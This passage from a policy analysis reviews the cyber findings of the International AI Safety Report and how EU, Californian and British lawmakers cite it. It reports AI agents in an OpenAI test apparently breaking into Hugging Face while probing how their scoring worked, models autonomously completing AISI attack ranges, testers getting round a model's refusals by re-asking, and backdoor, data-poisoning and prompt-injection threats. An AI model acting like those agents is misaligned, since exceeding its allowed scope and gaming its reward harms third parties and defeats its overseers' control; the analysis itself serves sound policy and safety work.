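### Top 3% in one contest, nothing in another

Bengio and colleagues used two capture-the-flag contests to show how uneven AI's abilities were. One AI system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved no tasks in PlaidCTF, a professional one. This fits the pattern in the January 2025 edition, where AI did well on short puzzles and badly on long ones.

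The contrast was already doubtful when the second edition came out. Three months earlier, in November 2025, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov published *GPT-5 at CTFs*, for which they entered OpenAI's model in elite contests. In one of the year's hardest, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors, one place behind the team ranked third in the world and one place ahead of the team ranked seventh.

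One contest is a noisy measure, since even the world number three finished 24th. The contests also had different tasks, and the researchers used different set-ups. Still, the zero at PlaidCTF was one system's score, and a lawmaker shouldn't read it as the limit of AI in 2025.

The summary at the head of the chapter also contains a mistake. It describes an AI agent that found 77% of the flaws in "one premier cyber competition", which placed it in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams. The 77% comes from the AI Cyber Challenge final, which had seven teams, all running automated systems. The ranking must come from somewhere else, possibly from one of the two contests between AI and human teams that Petrov and Volkov (2025) ran for *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. The sentence seems to merge two events, and it is in the part of the chapter that busy readers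 are most likely to quote.

### AI systems as targets

AI can be the target of an attack as well as the attacker's tool. In a separate box, Bengio and colleagues describe attackers who feed a system malicious inputs, corrupt the information it relies on, or interfere with its components before release. Bengio and colleagues had reported in November that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model misbehave when given particular prompts.

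The box pays most attention to *tampering*, or interfering with a system's development to change how it behaves later. A tamperer might plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for particular behaviour) or train the system to pursue a secret objective. Some researchers fear this could give a small group covert influence over very capable AI. Others think ordinary security measures will prevent it. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether tampering would work in practice.

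Prompt injection is the more immediate problem. If a hospital uses an AI system to screen incoming email for attacks, someone who can manipulate that system may not need to break into anything else first. The NCSC analysts had already warned that attacks on AI systems could give attackers access to connected networks.

### The balance, and the dilemma for governments

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still did not say whether AI favours attackers or defenders. They added a list of choices that might affect the answer, including who gets access to models, what research governments fund, and what standards AI tools must meet. Unlike criminals, defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check their quality.

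Companies had begun to respond by blocking accounts linked to known attackers, training classifiers to recognise requests for malware, and in some cases restricting products to vetted organisations. Vetting might help with dual use because it screens users rather than requests. But it can't stop anyone from running an open-weight model on their own machine, and it could exclude small defenders who don't know how to apply.

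### How the wording moved

| Publication | Main judgement on cyber | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, May 2024 | "No substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks | Systems solved basic exercises and failed at tasks with many steps |
| First edition, January 2025 | Risks "growing but currently limited" | Higher test scores, one real flaw found by Google's AI, company accounts of state hackers |
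| First Key Update, October 2025 | AI strengthens attackers and defenders; people working with AI are the main near-term threat | AI Cyber Challenge final, NCSC forecast, more company accounts |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | No separate judgement | Tests of safeguards |
| Second edition, February 2026 | "Strong evidence" that criminals and states use AI; effect on scale and severity uncertain | Anthropic's intrusion report, company threat reports, higher test scores |

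The judgements in the last three rows answer different questions, so they are not successive steps on one scale. The May 2024 judgement is about what AI could do, the January 2025 one is about how large the risk was, and the February 2026 one is about whether attackers were using AI. A government could accept all three without contradiction. The assessment of the balance between attack and defence hardly changed in almost two years.

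The sources behind the claim of "strong evidence" come almost entirely from industry. Bengio and colleagues mark industry sources with an asterisk, and every report they cite on state-linked groups using AI has one, as does the report of the November intrusion. In the table of threat types, 11 of the 14 sources have an asterisk, including all eight for the two threats that fall within the chapter, data theft and attack development. Tests of what AI can do come more often from universities and public institutes, so the findings on capability have more independent support than the findings on use.

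Some company sources also lack an asterisk. In the first Key Update, Bengio cites an Anthropic article on the limits of AI acting alone and a Google article on AI for defence without marking either, although the update's own definition covers anything an AI company publishes. A legislator who counts asterisks will therefore slightly undercount the company sources.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate, since a model that can run most of an intrusion sounds powerful, and reasons to keep quiet, since it also sounds dangerous. It isn't obvious which reasons are stronger. The best outside support comes from the NCSC, whose analysts judged in May 2025 that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to survey victims, look for flaws, trick people into giving access, write basic malware and sort stolen data. They drew on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic sources, so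 they may have seen evidence that no company published. Nobody outside government can check how much of the judgement rests on classified intelligence and how much on the same company reports.

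## Have the report's cyber findings held up since February 2026?

The second edition's cyber chapter was already about two months old when it was published. By December 2026, its main claims about what AI systems can do were out of date. Its claims about AI's effect on the amount of cybercrime have held up better, mostly because nobody has managed to measure that effect since.

### Can AI carry out a long attack?

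In the cyber chapter, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". They attributed this to basic failures, such as systems losing track of what they had already done.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out an attack with many steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small and weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and runs across about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

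Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the second edition, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. In April 2026 another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, became the first to finish the range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It finished in 3 of 10 attempts that month and 6 of 10 in May. The important change is that a model finished at all, since two sets of ten attempts could easily differ by that much through luck.

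Progress was faster than the evidence from 2025 suggested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, roughly the same period as the second edition. In early 2023, models could complete cyber tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes, and by mid-2025 they could complete tasks that take over an hour. If the length had kept doubling about every eight months, models would have managed a 20-hour task around spring 2028, two years later than they did. The comparison is rough, because the trend describes narrower tasks and AISI gave eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. Still, the February claim about long attacks was out of date within about two months.

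### What a range without defenders can show

To finish The Last Ones, a model must keep track of its progress over a long task and recover from its mistakes, abilities that Bengio and colleagues found missing. A stalled run is harder to interpret because, as AISI points out, it doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan.

But the range leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Suppose again that a criminal wants a hospital's patient records. On The Last Ones, he would start with a foothold inside the hospital's network. No security staff would be watching, setting off an alarm would have no consequences, and the computers on his route would have flaws planted for him to find. Success on such a range shows that a model could probably do the middle part of an attack on a badly run network, but not that it could get in or avoid being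 caught.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. Staff from SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its defences.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted route to the goal | Yes | No |
| Automated security software | No | Yes |
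| Defenders who respond to the attack | No | No |
| Intended starting point | Inside the network | Outside the protected systems, with no login |
| Result | 6 of 10 attempts (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) | 12 of 12 attempts (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |

AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in 11 of 12 runs, and a fault unrelated to the model ended the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

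The testers told the models to take over the administrator's account in the research part of the network, but not how to do it. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

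The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were much below 78%. That is reliable enough that the February claim no longer holds, at least for the best models on this kind of network.

This doesn't mean a criminal could do the same to a real company today. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was there to notice the intruder, and one Windows feature that protects passwords was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. AISI's researchers explain, in a passage Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that a set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than intended. AISI plans to fix this and to test the models from both outside and inside the network.

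Other features of the test probably made the score too low, since a person steering the model, better supporting software or a bigger budget could each have raised it. AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called them a significant step up but warned against treating them as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

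Bengio and colleagues made a similar point in February, when they wrote that performance in controlled settings gives "only limited insight into real-world attack potential". That warning applies to Zero Energy as much as it did to the capture-the-flag contests of 2025.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In February, nobody had reported an end-to-end autonomous attack. The incident that comes closest happened in July 2026, when a large group of AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share AI models. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its August incident report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also investigated and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

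The 2026 edition's statement "have not been reported" was true of the public record in February, but it is probably no longer true. The attack on Hugging Face is also strong evidence against the bolder "cannot yet" in the chapter's opening summary. People at OpenAI set up the test and supplied the computers, but they don't seem to have chosen the victim or guided the break-in, since they took a week to find out about it.

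The attack was an accident at one of the world's best-funded AI companies, and it used computing power that few criminals have. It shows that AI agents can break into a real company without direction, but not that a criminal gang could get them to break into a company of its choice.

The incident also fits awkwardly into the cyber chapter, which is about people who use AI to attack others, because nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. The closest match in the 2026 edition is in a separate section on loss of control, where Bengio and colleagues describe *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended shortcut to a good score. METR's account suggests something similar happened here. But a heading in the same section calls long-term autonomous operation "not yet feasible", which also looks dated.

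### Does AI make people better hackers?

Bengio and colleagues found it unclear whether AI had enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own skill. The best test since then is a randomised controlled trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research institute. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues describe it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). From September 2025 to January 2026, they gave 157 people, some novices and some with technical skills, hacking challenges that included three complete attack chains. Half of the participants had access to AI tools.

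On the easiest attack chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The differences in completion and speed were generally not statistically significant.

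The lack of a significant difference in the RAND results is consistent with both a useful boost for beginners and almost none. Suppose 80 of the 157 participants were novices, split evenly between the two groups, and about half of them completed the chain. Chance alone could then move the gap by about 22 points in either direction, so a real gain of 18 points could not be reliably detected.

The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skill, or enough motivation to keep going, without making them better at every later step. If they are right, AI might create more would-be attackers without creating many more competent ones.

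Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Criminals using a model without safeguards wouldn't lose that time, so the trial may understate how much AI could help them.

The bigger problem is that the participants used older models: o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. By the time RAND published the results on 28 May 2026, Mythos Preview had already finished The Last Ones. AISI's tests on Zero Energy also did not measure how much the newer models would help a human attacker. If a model can do the whole job from a one-line goal, the user's skill matters much less, and a trial that measures help with separate steps could miss most of the change. The February judgement on uplift still stands, but partly because nobody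 has published a comparable trial with the newer models.

### Findings that still stand

The evidence that attackers use AI is stronger than in February, and less of it comes from AI companies. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Organisations in several sectors told the agency about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model use ordinary hacking tools, plan steps, read the results and adapt. Some of the attacks took services offline or gave intruders a foothold. Separate AI-assisted attacks hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

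This evidence still doesn't settle whether AI has increased the total number of attacks. A rise in AI-assisted attacks could mean more attacks overall, or the same criminals using new tools. Organisations may also have become better at recognising when attackers use AI. Bengio and colleagues raised the same difficulty about the figures for 2024 and 2025.

Even a single attack can be hard to classify. In late November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions, took online services down after an attack. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack was AI-enabled. Martin (2026) notes in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or had carried out the attack itself. His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack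 "suggested" AI. If a government can't yet be sure what role AI played in an attack on its own department, any national count of AI-enabled attacks will be unreliable.

The NCSC also found that the recent attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and that their tools did nothing an ordinary attacker couldn't do, though the tools were faster, cheaper and more persistent. This agrees with Bengio and colleagues' judgement that AI had mainly sped up or scaled existing methods. But the models in Zero Energy devised techniques of their own, which is a reason to doubt that this will last.

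The dual-use problem has, if anything, got worse. Both a company checking its own network and a thief would gladly pay $168 for what GPT-6.2 Astra did. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies avoid enabling new attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities. This advice is sensible, but it restates the dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described in February without solving it.

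The report's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year has also held up. AISI measured the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its testers compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again. A full run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

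If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability. But a lawmaker who reads "less than a year" should probably plan for about six months.

The 2026 edition reached no conclusion on whether AI favours attackers or defenders, and nothing since then settles the question. Speaking for himself in an interview with Transformer before the India summit, Bengio went further, saying that AI's ability to help hackers had grown much faster than the ability to detect and block such use.

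### Has anyone corrected the report?

As of early December 2026, the 2026 edition does not seem to have been corrected or followed by a new Key Update. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report issued an amended press release on 5 February, two days after publication, but did not amend the report.

The lack of a Key Update is a little surprising, because the case for one was stronger after Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Hugging Face in July than it had been in autumn 2025. The latest edition still contains the "cannot yet" sentence and the muddled claim about an AI agent that found 77% of the flaws in a competition.

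After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reports. The advice concerned companies' assessments of their own networks, but by the same standard the second edition's account of AI's hacking ability is outdated, because it rests entirely on research from before December 2025.

### The September presentation in Kenya

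In September 2026, The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, still reported the report's findings as current news in its coverage of the release event at Daystar University. It said that attackers were increasingly using AI to find software flaws and write malicious code, and that there was not yet enough data to tell whether attackers or defenders had gained more. The article doesn't mention The Last Ones, which a model had finished five months earlier, or the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

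The newspaper article did little damage because the cyber findings it repeated still hold, and it left out the claims about autonomous attacks. That was as much luck as judgement, since a reporter with more space might well have included them. The article also presents the report as "proposing" safeguards against AI-enabled attacks, but Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards without making specific recommendations. A Kenyan legislator who read the article would get a fair idea of the problem in 2025 but slightly misunderstand the report's purpose.

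### Why read a dated synthesis?

Recent news coverage has errors of its own. The Jakarta Post carried an agency report that GPT-6.2 Astra took "just over five hours" to solve Zero Energy, but that was its fastest run, and the median was about three times as long. Mathur described Zero Energy as a weakly defended network, but AISI used that description for The Last Ones. Both mistakes appeared in otherwise careful coverage, and a legislator who had only the headlines could not catch them.

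The 2026 edition would help such a reader ask better questions. Bengio and colleagues explain why high scores on isolated tasks may not carry over to real attacks, why a rise in attacks doesn't prove that AI caused it, and why a safeguard on a closed model doesn't prevent misuse of an open one. These points hold whichever model is currently best. The report also lists the specific failures that kept AI from running long attacks, so when a model stopped failing in those ways, it was clear which conclusion no longer held.

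The best argument against relying on the report is that most readers won't recognize which of its claims are likely to go out of date. The report gives them little help, since it lists what AI "cannot yet" do alongside the dual-use dilemma, in the same confident tone. As a rough rule for now, a lawmaker can probably still quote the report on how hard it is to measure AI's effects, but its statements about what AI can't do need checking against the latest AISI results first.

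## Do the European Union and the United States cite the report when they define cyber harm?

Preparatory documents for an EU code and a California law cite the report, but the definitions of cyber harm in the code and the law do not. In December 2024, the experts drafting the EU's code for AI companies listed the Interim Report among the documents that helped them decide which risks to cover. In September 2025, a committee of the California legislature cited the January 2025 edition, including its cyber chapter, in an analysis of the bill that became the state's law on advanced AI. Both count as second-grade uses on the five-grade scale because they are citations in preparatory documents.

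### An early law and a later code

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, six months before the report's first full edition, so it could not cite that edition. The Interim Report came out in May 2024, almost certainly too late to influence the Act.

The Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models carry "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models, with a significant impact on the EU market, that can spread "at scale across the value chain". The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to, for example, public health or public security. The Act presumes a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The definition of systemic risk doesn't mention hacking, and the Act left particular risks to be identified in a code of practice.

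The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the work on safety describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that signs can use the Code to show regulators what it is doing, but following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. So a citation of the report in the Code would not be a citation in the operative text of a law.

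### Three versions of "cyber offence"

The drafters changed their definition twice. The first version is in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and the second is in its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The final version is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

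| Version | What counts as cyber offence | Examples in the text |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Risks related to "offensive cyber capabilities" | Finding or exploiting vulnerabilities |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Capabilities that could enable "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" | Automated vulnerability discovery, writing exploits, scaling up attacks |
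| Final Code, July 2025 | Enabling such attacks, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing their potential impact | The same, plus "operational use" |

Read literally, the first version would cover a model that helps a hospital's own staff find flaws in their software. The second limits the risk to large and sophisticated attacks. The third adds something close to uplift, because it depends on how much easier or more damaging attacks become. None of the versions specifies in numbers how many victims make an attack "large-scale" or how far the barriers must fall before the change is "significant".

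Three similarities in wording between the Code and the report belong in the weakest of the five grades. The phrase about barriers resembles the report's January 2025 edition, where Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI reduced the skill an attacker needed. But the Code's second draft already had almost the same phrase in its entry on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so the drafters may have reused their own wording. The name "cyber offence" matches the title of the report's 2025 chapter, and all three versions of the Code list the "offence-defence balance" among the sources of risk. Both terms were in the Code's first draft, two months before the January 2025 edition came out.

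Cyber offence is a "specified" systemic risk in the Code, so every company that signs has to assess it for each model the Code covers. The company works out how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It then compares the model with capability levels it has set itself. These levels must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached. A company might set a level at completing a simulated attack like The Last Ones without help. Each company therefore sets the numbers missing from the definition, and two companies could choose very different ones.

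Samwald and colleagues do give figures for a different attacker, an outsider trying to break into an AI company. They assume the equivalent of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. According to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, a company has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

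### The citation in the second draft

In the first draft, the drafters asked readers what criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic. They gave their own answer in the second draft, which came out on 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. One of their criteria, "coverage", was that major international frameworks had sufficiently recognised the risk. Their four examples were the Interim Report (cited by its full title), a code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process, an interim report by a UN advisory body, and an OECD paper on AI's future risks and benefits.

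The report thus helped to justify putting cyber offence on the list, but it didn't supply the definition. The Interim Report shows that an international group of scientists considered the risk worth examining, which is all the criterion required, even though its main cyber finding was "no substantial evidence yet". It doesn't show that AI could already enable the "large-scale sophisticated" attacks in the draft's definition.

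The drafters could not have cited the January 2025 edition, which was still six weeks from publication, but one of them, Yoshua Bengio, knew what was in it. He was chairing both the report and the Code's working group on technical safeguards, and his team had finished writing the new edition two weeks before the draft appeared. Daniel Privitera, who co-wrote the Interim Report, was one of his vice-chairs on the Code. Another group, under Matthias Samwald, was responsible for identifying risks, but the chairs and vice-chairs of all three safety groups presented that part of the draft together.

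This overlap isn't improper, since the EU wanted experts and there aren't many. But it makes the citation weaker evidence that lawmakers find the report useful, because two of the people citing it had helped to write it. The report's findings could also have shaped the Code through Bengio without being cited, and the five grades can't measure that.

### What happened to the citation

By July 2025, the passage explaining the choice of risks no longer named any frameworks. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues refer there only to "international approaches" and point to Article 56(1) and recital 110 of the AI Act. Neither the chapter's recitals nor its appendix on systemic risks names the January 2025 edition of the report, which had been out for more than five months.

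It is unclear why the drafters removed the names. They may have preferred to rely on the Act's own words, which are safer in a legal dispute than a list of reports. The final chapter does mention a RAND report on protecting model weights, as an example of guidance that a company can measure its security against. The International AI Safety Report could not be used in this way, since it makes no specific recommendations for companies to follow.

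Two other parts of the Code could still lead companies to use the report. For each risk, signatories must gather information that doesn't depend on their own model, and one suggested method is a literature review. A company that reviewed the literature on AI and hacking would probably come across the report. When signatories look for further systemic risks, they must also consider relevant information from initiatives that the EU's AI Office has endorsed for that purpose. Samwald and colleagues give the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example. If the AI Office endorsed the report in the same way, signatories would have to consider it.

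### What California's committee took from the report

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take extensive safety measures. He then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and in June 2025 they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. State Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower and relied mainly on disclosure. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 adopts key elements of the experts' report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

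The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites the International AI Safety Report in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for its hearing on 11 September. The committee names the report and Bengio in its main text and cites the January 2025 edition in at least eight footnotes. A ninth footnote, which cites page 123 of "Id.", probably refers to the report too, although "Id." strictly refers to the source cited just before, a one-sentence statement that has no page 123. The committee uses the report to define AI agents and artificial general intelligence, to describe how fast the computing power behind AI is growing, and to sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

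The committee's paragraph on cyberattacks is three sentences long, and its only footnote cites page 72 of the report. The committee says AI can find and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously, which lowers the technical barriers for attackers. Malicious groups, including state-sponsored ones, can use this to launch large-scale attacks on people, organisations and critical infrastructure such as power grids.

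The International AI Safety Report was more cautious than the committee. The committee left out the "currently limited" half of the report's main judgement, along with the evidence behind it. It also mentioned power grids without the report's caveat that there was no public evidence of anyone using AI to automate attacks on industrial equipment. A legislator who read only the committee's paragraph would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was.

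The rest of the analysis partly makes up for this. Earlier, the committee wrote that AI agents had carried out cyberattacks in tests with "some success", which is closer to the report. It also listed widespread harm by malicious actors among the "less-established" risks that scientists were still debating. But the caveat is a page away from the claim, and the cyber paragraph doesn't refer back to it.

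The committee also treats "frontier models" and "general purpose AI" as the same thing, but in the International AI Safety Report, general-purpose AI is a much broader term that includes small models anyone can download. SB 53 covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, ten times the EU's figure. A criminal's downloaded model could easily fall below that threshold, so evidence that hackers use general-purpose AI isn't necessarily evidence about the models the law covers.

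The report's argument about timing may have been the part most useful to the committee. Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, while those that wait may be unprepared when a risk suddenly grows. Newsom had said in his veto message that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". An international scientific report that presented the risks as serious and described the gaps in the evidence was a convenient source for a committee trying to meet that demand. The dilemma doesn't favour either choice, and the committee used it to support a bill that calls for a good deal of disclosure from companies but sets few safety standards.

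### How SB 53 defines a catastrophic cyberattack

SB 53 has no separate definition of cyber harm. It defines "catastrophic risk", and a cyberattack is one way in which such a risk can arise. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

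The model must also have done one of three things in that incident. The first, which covers hacking, is acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The other two are giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and evading the control of its developer or user.

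Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to attack a hospital's network, and 60 patients are seriously injured when the computers fail. That is enough victims, but the cyberattack clause would apply only if his part in the attack didn't count as meaningful supervision. If he steered the model through every step, the clause wouldn't cover the attack. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage, so a breach that cut a company's market value by billions might not meet the $1 billion threshold.

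Short summaries of this definition can mislead. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, lists the casualty threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four items joined by "or" in its explainer *California's SB 53*. That suggests any unsupervised cyberattack is a catastrophic risk, when the attack must also threaten harm on the required scale. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection makes a smaller error in its synopsis by shortening "death or serious injury" to deaths.

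An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the bill's casualty threshold as more than 100 deaths, but by September 2025 it was 50 people. The committee's discussion of the threshold does not link either figure to the International AI Safety Report.

The committee didn't cite the report either when it explained why it included cyberattacks. It argued that launching a large-scale cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model can write the malicious code and find the weaknesses to use it on. This argument follows the advice of the governor's experts, who told lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the test that Bengio and colleagues had described in January 2025 for open-weight models. The idea may have come from many places, so this is another case where similar wording doesn't show that lawmakers used the report.

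### Did the report reach the bill indirectly?

The committee names the vetoed SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* as influences on SB 53's scope. The International AI Safety Report isn't among them, which fits with the committee's use of it as background on the risks.

The international report may have had an indirect influence if the governor's experts relied on it. The committee's analysis doesn't show whether they did. It quotes the experts at length on marginal risk, transparency and incident reporting, but none of those passages mentions the international report. However, the California and EU groups shared at least one member, Rishi Bommasani. The committee cites him as a lead author of the California report, and he had also been a vice-chair for the EU's Code, in the group on transparency and copyright.

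### New York's different test

New York's RAISE Act also concerns the most advanced models. It was still a proposal when the Future of Privacy Forum compared it with California's law, and it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. California's law requires only a foreseeable and material risk. The difference could matter a great deal for cyberattacks. If a company thought there was a 2% chance that its model would carry out a billion-dollar attack unsupervised, that attack would be foreseeable, but few people would call it probable.

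According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York has since completed the Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final wording may therefore differ from the version in that comparison. We can also infer little from one California committee's use of the report about the sources behind bills in New York, Illinois or Congress, or about the evidence that federal agencies use.

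### Which parts of SB 53 can follow new evidence?

The committee relied on the January 2025 edition, and Newsom signed the bill the month before the first Key Update came out. Later findings could affect the law only through amendments.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review recent evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and to recommend whether to change some of the law's definitions. The department must consider standards and guidance from other jurisdictions and international bodies, and consult academics, companies and developers of open-source models. It could reasonably draw on a new edition of the report in that review.

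The review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". New evidence about hacking could lead the department to recommend that the law cover smaller models or more companies, for example if cheaper models became good at long attacks. The department doesn't have to consider whether 50 people is the right threshold for catastrophic risk, or whether an attack that a human directs should count. Legislators would have to take up those questions themselves to change that definition.

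## Do the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia cite it?

British parliamentarians cite the report, but usually over fears that people will lose control of AI and seldom over hacking. A campaign group made the clearest use of it in work on a cyber law. Ministers have mostly quoted AISI instead, even though the UK commissioned the report. The Australian government promotes the report on its website, but that is not the same as using it. There is too little evidence to give Canada a grade.

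### What peers and MPs have heard

A member of the House of Lords mentioned the report's second edition on 3 February 2026, the day it came out, during an exchange on superintelligence. The peer described it as a scientific assessment guided by 100 experts from 30 countries, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a website that reproduces parliamentary debates. Just before that, the government's spokesperson had told the House that the UK was "convening global partners to build shared understanding of frontier risks", but didn't mention the report, which is probably the best example of this.

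The House of Lords Library, which writes briefings for peers, used the January 2025 edition to explain how humans might lose control of AI. It wrote that 30 countries commissioned the report, but only the UK commissioned it. Both uses are fourth-grade and concern AI risk in general.

In January 2026, PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, sent written evidence to the committee of MPs examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It quoted a list of capabilities from page 19 of the January 2025 edition, including "gaining unauthorised access to digital systems". The passage is probably about loss of control rather than hacking, because the list also includes evading human oversight, and California's committee took its claim about cyberattacks from page 72.

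PauseAI UK also cited the first Key Update, once to argue for more frequent reports on how the law is working. The bill would require the government to report to Parliament at least every five years, and the group wanted a report every two. It quoted Bengio's explanation that AI moves too fast for one publication a year, alongside AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI can do alone doubles about every eight months. At that pace, the tasks would become 8 times longer in two years and about 180 times longer in five. The trend can't be relied on to last five years, but such rapid growth makes a five-year gap between reports look careless.

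PauseAI UK took its evidence on attacks from British agencies, quoting the NCSC's forecast and its count of nationally significant incidents, which had risen by 130% in a year. Like the others, the submission is a fourth-grade use. It went to a committee working on a cyber bill, but it isn't a preparatory document because a campaign group wrote it to change the bill.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, came closer to the report's cyber evidence on 8 January 2026. In the debate published as Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), he described the espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected the previous September, and said that AI was "autonomously executing code" to breach organisations and nations. "Autonomously" was a little strong, because the second edition, a month later, described what seems to be the same case with people stepping in at critical decision points. He then turned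 to researchers' warnings about controlling AI and named Bengio, but Bengio often speaks for himself, so naming him isn't by itself a citation of the report.

### Ministers have their own source

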